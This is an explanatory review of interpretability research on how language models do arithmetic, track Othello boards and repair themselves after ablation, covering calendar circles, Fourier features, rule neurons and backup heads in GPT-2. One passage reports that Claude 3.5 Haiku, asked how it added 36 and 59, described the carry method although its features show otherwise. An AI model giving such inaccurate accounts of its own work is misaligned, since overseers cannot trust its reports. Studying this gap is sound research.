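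Engels and colleagues then asked the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. At the token for the day or month, they moved the activation to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. They concluded that the models use these circles to do modular addition, and called them "the fundamental unit of computation" for such questions.

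This was a reasonable step from Nanda and colleagues' finding that small transformers add by rotating around a circle. Models that could answer questions requiring addition modulo 7 and 12 had circles with 7 and 12 positions. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that the idea is appealing because a circle with 12 positions would make the return from December to January automatic.

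But the experiment only changed the input to the addition. Moving August to September on the circle should move the answer by one month whether the model then rotates around that circle or converts September to 9 and adds. The result shows that later layers read the month from the circle, but not how they add. The Othello edits had a similar weakness, because the "black" and "mine" hypotheses predicted the same outcome.

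Some results also suggested that the circles were not enough. GPT-2 has them, but it answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly. Mistral and Llama did very badly on direct questions such as 5 + 3 modulo 7, which might have been easy for them if they had a general ability to add on a 7-position circle.

### Base-10 addition in Llama

Sheridan Feucht, Tal Haklay and colleagues tested the rotation hypothesis in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B plain sums such as "6 + 8 =" and questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. The intervals in these questions went up to two full cycles, such as "twenty-four months after".

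The model's errors were already evidence against rotation, because passing December on a circle should be no harder than passing June. The model answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55 per cent when the count passed December. Some of those questions involved long intervals, but accuracy was still only 68 per cent when the sum was between 13 and 24.

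To find where the model does the addition, Feucht and colleagues ran interchange tests with distributed alignment search, separately for each task and each variable (the starting month, the interval and the answer). In all three calendar tasks, the answer emerged at the last token of the question in layer 18. Just before that layer's neurons, swapping the starting month had the predicted effect in 93 per cent of tests, and swapping the interval did in 98 per cent. Just after them, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and the answer could now be swapped, with 85 per cent success. For weekdays, the three corresponding success rates were all above 98 per cent.

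Plain sums fitted the same pattern less closely. Swapping one of the two numbers before the layer's neurons worked only 62 to 64 per cent of the time, while swapping the answer after them worked 97 per cent. Separate searches on the four tasks found directions that overlapped far more than random directions would, which suggested that the tasks shared a mechanism.

Feucht and colleagues then used probes to look for the circle. They found it in every layer at the token for the starting month or day. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. They searched only the five directions with the most variation, so they could have missed a fainter circle, and this result alone would not rule out rotation.

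In the decisive experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied a model's activations for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model output 14, as expected if it adds 6 to 8, August's number, and converts the result to a month later. A model that adds on a 12-position circle could not distinguish 14 from 2, because both would be February. Questions with the same month as the answer but different sums also produced different numbers.

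This worked more than 60 per cent of the time across all the month questions, if outputs exactly 100 too large count as successes. The model often favoured 114 alongside 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that it may not represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions, because those questions never require it. The copied activations never made the model output a month.

The same experiment helps explain the errors after December. The model gave a wrong answer to "twenty months after October", but its activations at layer 18 produced the correct sum of 30 when copied. This happened in 63 per cent of tests that used questions the model had got wrong. In those cases it had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month. Copying also worked in the other direction, and the activations for 6 + 8 led to February when placed in a month question. The success rate was close to the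 model's normal accuracy for months and at least 40 per cent for all three calendar tasks.

### The neurons that do the adding

The model represents the sum at layer 18 as Fourier features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these features on plain sums and found the same circles in the calendar tasks. Queloz and Beckmann point out that 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19 on the period-5 circle, but the period-20 circle separates them. The first hypothesis was right that the model uses circles to add but wrong about their periods, which come from the decimal system and not from the calendar.

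Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer, write strongly to the directions that hold the answer to plain sums. Nearly all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among them. Feucht and colleagues set these 28 to zero in one test and all the layer's other neurons to zero in another. The calendar results below are for intervals of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged model | 28 neurons set to zero | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Guessing |
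|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The 28 neurons clearly account for most of this layer's effect, but the model still does much better than guessing without them, so other components must contribute. The list may also be incomplete, because Feucht and colleagues chose the cut-off by eye. When only the 28 neurons remained, most of the new errors in plain sums involved large numbers, for which long periods matter most.

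Two of the neurons deal with whether the sum is odd or even. Setting only these two to zero moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as expected from removing period 2.

Steering gave weaker support. Feucht and colleagues replaced the model's Fourier features in calendar questions with those of a chosen sum, so that setting the sum to 6 should make the model answer June. This worked on average, but only when they made the features ten times their normal size. It worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". The features at layer 18 therefore affect the answer but don't fully control it.

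The weekday results are also harder to interpret than those for months. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday activations into plain sums, the answers were 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5. The steering experiments worked best when Saturday was treated as 0. Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings after seeing the results and call this part "messy". The 28 neurons matter for weekdays too, but it is unclear how the model numbers the days.

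They also did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February, and they studied only one model. Mistral 7B, which Engels and colleagues tested, might compute the answers to the same questions differently.

### Why the circle was weak evidence

The shape of a representation does not determine what a network computes with it. The small transformers used a circle as part of their method of addition, but Nanda and colleagues established this by tracing the angles through the neurons to the output. In Llama, the calendar circle holds the starting month and later the answer, while the addition in between uses other circles. Regularities in the training text can also produce a calendar circle, even if the model computes nothing with it.

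*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested another inference from the same circle, that it represents time continuously, with the hours lying between one day and the next. This inference came from Engels and colleagues' finding that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far. They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for Wednesday along the circle towards the next or previous day. This barely changed the hour the model predicted. Moving the activation in a direction outside the circle,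 taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

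## Do networks run one exact algorithm or add up many approximate rules?

Knowing which variables a network uses does not tell us how it computes one from another. Column addition is an exact algorithm, because the same few steps give the right answer for any two numbers. A network could instead answer most questions correctly by combining many heuristics, each of which covers only some inputs and is sometimes wrong.

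People use exact procedures to add numbers and to follow a game of Othello, so it was natural to look for such procedures in networks that do these tasks. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions two obvious guesses about how a language model adds, that it memorized a huge table of sums or that it uses the longhand method taught at school. Researchers who examined individual neurons instead found large numbers of narrow rules, although others have described some of the same models as running a single algorithm on angles.

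### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models with no extra training in arithmetic: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were calculations such as "226 − 68 =", with any of the four basic operations and numbers up to 300. These models have a single token for every number in the relevant range, so they must produce the whole answer at once, not digit by digit. To find the mechanism, the researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly. The detailed results are for Llama3-8B, and the other models gave similar ones.

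Activation patching revealed a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last token. There, neurons in the second half of the network raise the score of the right answer. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needs 20.

To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Nikankin and colleagues set the rest of the network to its average activations and divided the right answer's score by the highest score of any answer. They then rescaled the result so that the whole model gets 1 and a model with every component averaged gets 0. The circuit averaged 0.96, which means that the right answer's score stays at or near the highest, not that the circuit gets 96 per cent of calculations right.

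About 200 neurons per layer in the circuit, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness, a total of 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed a recognizable pattern. Some neurons respond when a number or the result lies in a certain range, or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Others respond to particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or to two equal numbers.

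They then automated the matching of neurons to rules. If a rule covers 9,000 prompts, for example, their program takes the 9,000 prompts on which a neuron contributes most, and counts the neuron as following the rule if the rule covers more than 60 per cent of them. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons followed at least one rule.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the 60 per cent threshold is much easier to reach for broad rules than narrow ones. Half of all prompts begin with an even number, so a neuron with random activations would overlap with the rule "the first number is even" about 50 per cent of the time. The program also had a long list of rules to try on each neuron. Experiments that removed the neurons provide better evidence that the rules matter.

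### How weak rules add up to 158

One of the neurons active for 226 − 68 is number 12439 in layer 24. It responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range, which include the right answer, 158, but also wrong ones such as 157 and 168.

Other rules can narrow the answer down. In a simplified example, suppose this neuron and four others each respond to one property of the result, and each adds one point to every number with that property.

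| Property of the result | 148 | 151 | 157 | **158** | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| Between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2 | **5** | 3 |

No other number gets more than three points. The answer would still be 158 if any one of the five neurons were missing, but if both the second and the last were missing, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. The real model has many more neurons, and their contributions differ in size. Some respond to only one of the two numbers, for example to the fact that 226 is even. These supply information that later neurons can use, rather than favouring particular answers directly.

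Nikankin and colleagues tested the idea by setting to zero all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell more on prompts that the rule covered than on others. This partial drop is what one would expect if every answer depends on several rules.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose a prompt, worked out which rules covered it and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from rules that did not cover the prompt. The rule labels therefore predict which neurons a particular calculation depends on.

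Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on prompts that too few rules covered, but when they compared 50 prompts it got right with 50 it got wrong, the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly higher on the prompts the model got right, so they concluded that errors come mainly from rules that promote the right answer too weakly. The evidence for this is thin, because the model gives whichever answer scores highest, and they did not measure how much the same neurons promoted wrong answers.

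The rules might also have replaced an earlier, more orderly method during training. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a method in saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, starting from the earliest that was good at arithmetic. In every version, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, so they found no sign of a separate method that worked without the rules.

### Addition on a helix

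Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied very similar models to Nikankin and colleagues but reached a different conclusion. Both studies used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also used Llama3.1-8B. The models had to add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the sums right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98 per cent.

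They proposed that these models represent a number *a* by its size together with its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

activation for *a* ≈ *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), ..., cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

The list in brackets has nine entries, and *C* is a table of weights fitted to the model's activations. With one circle, the points would form an ordinary helix, which turns as it rises. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the four-circle version a helix.

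To test whether GPT-J uses this information, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the value the formula gives for the right number. They measured how much this raised the right answer's score, and compared the formula with other replacements. These are the results at the best layer.

| Replacement | Rise in the right answer's score |
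|---|---|
| The real activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix formula | 7.21 |
| Circles without the size term | 6.83 |
| The directions with the most variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in *a* | 3.09 |

A formula with nine terms therefore preserves most of the information the model needs about the number. Most of that information is in the circles, since leaving out the size term makes little difference. The formula did less well on some other tasks. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, the directions with the most variation gave 6.65 and the helix only 5.16, so the model's representation of numbers must have structure that the helix leaves out.

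Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models add using the Clock algorithm, rotating around these circles as small transformers do in modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for *a* + *b*, and later neurons use that helix to raise the score of the answer.

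One per cent of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough for the model to answer 80 per cent of the prompts correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of these neurons as a sum of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance. Up to layer 18, the neurons depended mainly on *a* and *b* separately, and from layer 19 onwards mainly on *a* + *b*.

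The researchers suspect that the neurons add the two numbers with the same trigonometric identities as the small transformers, but they could not isolate this calculation. That is a serious gap, because rotation distinguishes the Clock from other ways of adding. A set of neurons with rules about last digits and approximate sizes could also take in two helices and produce a third. Finding circles before and after the addition does not show that the model rotates around them, as the calendar questions had shown in Llama.

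Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods in the same model. They found that the helix for *a* + *b* had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, although Llama was by far the best at addition. They suggest that Llama's more complicated neurons may be the reason.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for its neurons, made up of 30 million features that are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They then traced which features influenced one another when the model answered a particular prompt.

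"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, going from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". Neither path is enough to give the answer, but together they single out 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be off by up to four without changing the answer, and the model doesn't have to carry anything from the units to the tens.

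The researchers tested these paths by suppressing features in the real model. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the units place while keeping the tens. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. So the paths are real, but the description of them is not exact enough to predict every change.

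The key step in the last-digit path is a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 together with one ending in 9. There is a mathematical reason why a network needs such an intermediate step. A simple neuron fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. If each of the two numbers makes its own separate contribution, then

input for (1 + 4) + input for (2 + 3) = input for (1 + 3) + input for (2 + 4)

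because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the neuron fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot respond to all sums of 5 and nothing else. A network can get round this by first using separate neurons for particular combinations and then merging their outputs.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 performs a narrow calculation, but the model also uses it outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a publication year that ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

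When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the features behind its answer of 95 were the same as for the shorter prompt. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. Relying on the model's explanation would therefore have led researchers back to the textbook hypothesis.

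Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. It traces the substitute features, which reproduce the model's behaviour imperfectly, so the researchers have to check each explanation by changing the model itself.

### Rules and rotation as two levels of description

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes research on arithmetic as divided into two camps, one that finds algorithms and one that finds heuristics. The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same neurons. Suppose the input to a neuron is

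cos(2π(*a* + *b* − 8)/10) − 0.9

If a neuron fires only on positive inputs, and its input is 0.1 when the sum ends in 8 and negative for every other last digit, it responds only to sums that end in 8. Nikankin and colleagues would be right to classify this neuron as a digit rule, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would also be right to describe it as a wave with a period of 10.

Other rules are harder to describe as waves. A wave with a period of 100 that is high for results from 150 to 180 is equally high from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280, so the neuron for 226 − 68 needs some other information about size. Anthropic's researchers also found features for sums that begin with certain digits, and these features have no simple description as waves. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as one ingredient of the rules.

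The two descriptions can also lead to different predictions about accuracy. Exact rotation works equally well for every pair of numbers, while a collection of rules can work better for some pairs than for others. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied did worse when both numbers were large, which rotation alone does not predict. But noise in the circles or extra difficulty with sums above 99 could have the same effect, so the errors don't show which description is right.

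*Arithmetic in the Wild*, which found that Llama computes ordinary base-10 sums to answer questions about months, comes closest to testing this directly. The 28 neurons that matter most at layer 18 fall into groups, one for each period. Within a group, the neurons' activations vary periodically with the sum, at the same period as the circle they write to. Each neuron can therefore follow its own rule, such as one for odd or even sums, while the group together computes one Fourier feature of the answer. At least at this layer, the rules look like parts of a more general method.

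That result does not extend to all of Nikankin and colleagues' neurons. Feucht and colleagues chose their 28 neurons because they write strongly to the directions that hold the sum, which favours neurons with a clear period. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the final answer and found important ones in all 16 layers they examined. Their example for 226 − 68 is in layer 24, six layers after the sum appears in the closely related model that Feucht and colleagues studied. A neuron that late may be helping to turn a result computed in earlier layers into the right token. GPT-J shows the same division, with later neurons depending mainly on *a* + *b*. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from looking at different stages of the calculation.

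Other recent work supports the importance of the rule neurons but does not settle how they add. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats and mostly followed the same kinds of rule in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the addition and subtraction errors.

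This shows that the same neurons carry the answer in every format. But their activations in a successful run may already contain that answer, so copying them would correct the output whether the model had computed it with rules or rotation. Naganna and colleagues also took their rule types from the earlier study, so their labels depend on its assumptions.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) compared explanations more directly, though for a different task, judging which of two quantities is larger. A combination of heuristics about the numbers and the units predicts language models' behaviour on this task better than the other explanations tested. The researchers point out that a model may contain both these heuristics and an exact calculation, and that their methods cannot single out one algorithm.

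The answer may also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* reports that models trained only on addition develop circles if the sum takes several tokens, because they have to compute each part modulo 1,000. If the sum is a single token, several methods work, and whether circles appear depends on the optimizer. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied models in which each number tested was a single token, and both expect that models that split numbers into digits may work differently.

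### Why Othello-GPT cannot replay a game move by move

A person following a game of Othello keeps one board in mind and updates it after every move. To work out which discs the 30th move flips, they use the board as it stood after the 29th. A short computer program does the same with a loop that repeats the update for each move.

Othello-GPT cannot do this for a whole game, because it has only eight layers. At each layer, an attention head can read what the residual stream at earlier moves contains when that layer begins. It cannot read anything that later layers will add there. If the finished board for one move is ready after layer 3, the network can first use it for the next move in layer 4. The board for that move is then ready after layer 4 at the earliest, and the board for the move after it no earlier than layer 5. In general,

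layer at which board *t* is ready ≥ layer at which board *t* − 1 is ready + 1

A full game has 60 moves, so this method would need about 60 layers. Adding more neurons to each layer would not help. The network also cannot write the board down and read it back later, because its input contains only the moves.

The network therefore has to work out most of the board in parallel from the whole list of moves. It can't follow the obvious exact procedure of computing each board from the finished previous one, although layer 3 at one move can use layer 2's unfinished estimate of the board from the move before.

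### One rule for one part of the board

In 2024, a team in Neel Nanda's summer research programme set out to discover what the network does instead. A working note from the project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one example in detail. It concerns L1N421, which is neuron 421 in layer 1 (the second layer, because the numbering starts from zero). The neuron carries out this rule:

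If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

These squares lie in a line next to A4. The rule makes sense because discs that a move has just trapped count as "theirs" on the next turn. But it is only a guess, because the move on A4 may have trapped discs in another direction and left this line unchanged.

In 13 of the 50 games the note examines, at least one of B4 and C4 did not belong to the opponent after the move on A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one of them held a "mine" disc, but the neuron fired and pushed the model's representation of the board in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the mistake by layer 4 at the latest.

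The note also explains how the network checks whether B4 is occupied. One neuron in layer 0 detects the move on A4 and activates L1N421. Another inhibits L1N421 if B4 does not appear earlier in the list of moves. Three attention heads bring the information about B4 to the current move.

Even where the rule works, it is only a small part of the explanation. In the game where the researchers first noticed it, L1N421 accounted for about 37 per cent of the shift of C4 towards "theirs" between two layers. About 60 per cent of the neuron's activation came from the move on A4, so the rule explained 20 to 25 per cent of the shift. Two other neurons that push several squares in the same line towards "theirs" accounted for another 30 per cent of that layer's contribution.

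A person would apply the same flipping rule anywhere on the board, but L1N421 applies it to only one line. The team's best guess was that the network combines many such local rules to work out the whole board. One detailed example cannot establish this, and the team acknowledged that the network might also have learned a more compact algorithm.

### From the board to the legal moves

The team found stronger evidence of rules in the later layers, where the network uses the board to choose moves. Each arrangement of discs in a line that makes a move legal, such as the one on C0, D1 and E2, counts as one pattern. The board has 1,036 patterns, 15 to 18 for each square.

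Researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Each neuron had an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 positions. The F1 score combines how often a neuron is right when it fires with the share of relevant positions it detects, and a perfect score is 1. In layers 4 to 6 alone, neurons scoring above 0.99 covered 75.2 per cent of the 1,036 patterns. With a threshold of 0.9 and fewer restrictions on which neurons counted, coverage rose to 90.6 per cent.

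These rules are approximate in a different sense from the rule for A4, which is a real heuristic because it is sometimes wrong and depends on other parts of the network to correct it. A complete list of all 1,036 patterns would find the legal moves exactly, even though it would be much longer than the rule in the game's instructions. A network can therefore use many local rules and still have an exact algorithm for this part of the task.

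A neuron that detects a pattern may also have little effect on the output. When the team removed pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5 per cent on average, compared with a change of 0.03 per cent for other squares, so the effect was specific but small. In the last layer, removing such neurons raised the probability of the move by 15 per cent, which means that they normally lower the probability of legal moves. The team suggested that this helps the network give all legal moves the same probability, which training on random games rewards.

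Aditya Singh, Zihang Wen and colleagues developed a more systematic test in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether D1 is "theirs". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

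The other neurons may still follow rules. A pattern that traps three discs involves five squares, so four questions are not enough to check it completely. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss such rules and rules that depend on several neurons together.

They then replaced the well-described neurons with the predictions of their trees, and the network still chose legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons sharply reduced its accuracy. To test whether the rules were specific, they removed the neurons that responded to one pattern for each square, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. These were the results outside the middle of the board:

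| Effect of removing the neurons | Their own pattern present | Different pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases where the move lost over 99% of its probability | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| Accuracy on legal moves afterwards | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The tenfold difference in the second row is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But more than 92 per cent of the moves kept at least some of their probability after the researchers removed the neurons for the relevant pattern. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways to predict these moves, which their method does not capture. The same result could occur if other components take over when these neurons are missing.

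The trees also take the board as given, so they explain little about how the network computes it. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jim Maar that found "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from move to move across the whole board. Singh and colleagues describe these circuits as explicitly not rule-based. The circuits are evidence that local rules like the one for A4 don't produce the entire board.

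The limit on depth does not rule out circuits of this kind. They cannot pass a fully computed board from each move to the next through all 60 moves, but they can carry provisional information about many squares forward within a few layers. The network could use local rules to estimate which pieces the latest move flipped and general circuits to add the effects of earlier moves. Singh and colleagues did not measure how much each contributes to the final board.

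## How do backup components mislead experiments that remove parts?

When Singh and colleagues removed pattern-detecting neurons from Othello-GPT, other components may have taken over their function. The best-known case of such compensation is in the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the right name.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on a task called indirect object identification. The task is to finish a sentence by naming the person who receives something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The measure of performance was the margin, the score for the right name minus the score for the other name. Over 100,000 sentences the margin averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable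 as the wrong one, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time.

### The proposed circuit

A person could do this task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 attention heads works the same way.

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before. Another group, the induction heads, supplies the same information by a different route.
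2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this record and change what the next heads look for, so that those heads pay less attention to "John".
3. Three name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise the score of the name they attend to.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another along chosen connections. They also calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

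If the name movers produce the answer, removing them should stop the model from favouring "Mary". Wang and colleagues removed all three by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that contained three different names. The model's margin in favour of "Mary" fell by only 5 per cent.

After removing all three name movers at once, the researchers traced the output again and found other heads writing the name. They picked the eight with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like name movers even in the intact model. The other four varied, and some copied "John" as well as, or instead of, "Mary". The eight make up almost a third of the final circuit, and the researchers found them only by repeating the trace after the removal.

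### Why removing one part at a time fails

Suppose head A adds 3 points to the margin, and head B adds 3 points only if A has not already done so.

| Removed | A adds | B adds | Margin | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | – |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

When either of two heads is enough for a task, a researcher who removes one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the model needs at least one of them. The overlapping arithmetic rules in language models cause a milder version of this problem. Testing every combination of heads is impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and the name movers and their backups form a group of 11.

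Faithfulness scores have the same weakness. A circuit that contains only A gets a margin of 3, the same as the whole model, so it looks perfect. They differ only once A is removed from both, when the model still gets 3 but the circuit gets 0. Wang and colleagues turned this into a test of completeness. If a circuit is complete, removing any set of its heads from both the circuit and the whole model should leave the two with similar margins.

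The researchers' circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups such as the name movers. But when they searched for the sets whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original margin. Measuring faithfulness had done little to reveal this problem. The full circuit's margin was within 0.46 of the model's, and a smaller version without any backup heads came even closer, within 0.1.

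In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the real heads resemble A and B. On their sentences, removing the three name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups make up for part of the loss.

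Their method for finding such heads removes each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after the name movers have been removed, and ranks the heads by how much larger the effect is the second time. Given one of the eight backups and one other head, it ranks the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary ablation and 50 per cent for guessing. The method works only if researchers already know which heads to remove first.

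### Heads that push against the right answer

Wang and colleagues also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head, counting from zero), that lower the score of the right name. They called these heads negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, since a confident mistake produces a high loss in training.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", because it has just appeared. The head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which helps the correct word, "war". When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this behaviour, it kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions. Lowering the score of "Mary" is therefore one case of the head's general behaviour, which is to suppress words that the model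 is about to repeat.

Copy suppression makes ablation misleading even when there is no backup component. Suppose a name mover adds 1 point to the margin and a negative head subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net contribution of 0.3. Without the name mover, the negative head has nothing to suppress, so both contributions disappear and the margin falls by only 0.3, although the name mover had added 1.

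McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two negative heads account for 39 per cent of the repair after the name movers are removed. The backup heads work differently, attending less to a name when the name movers have already copied it and more when they have not. It is unclear what they respond to, because deleting the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes "Mary" made little difference to most backup heads.

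### How common is self-repair?

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. When they removed one layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often compensated for part of the lost effect.

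*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested several model families on general text for self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other components have made up 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next.

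Some of the compensation came from normalization, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model calculates its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains counts for more. If the right token's score is 15, scaling it up by 2 per cent adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30 per cent of a removed head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

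They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it when the head is removed. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of the loss in over 40 per cent of cases. These percentages can't be added to the 39 per cent for copy suppression, because that is a share of the repair on one task, not of a head's effect on general text. Normalization seems to matter less in the name task. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the backup heads' effect still grew about 80 per cent as much as it did otherwise.

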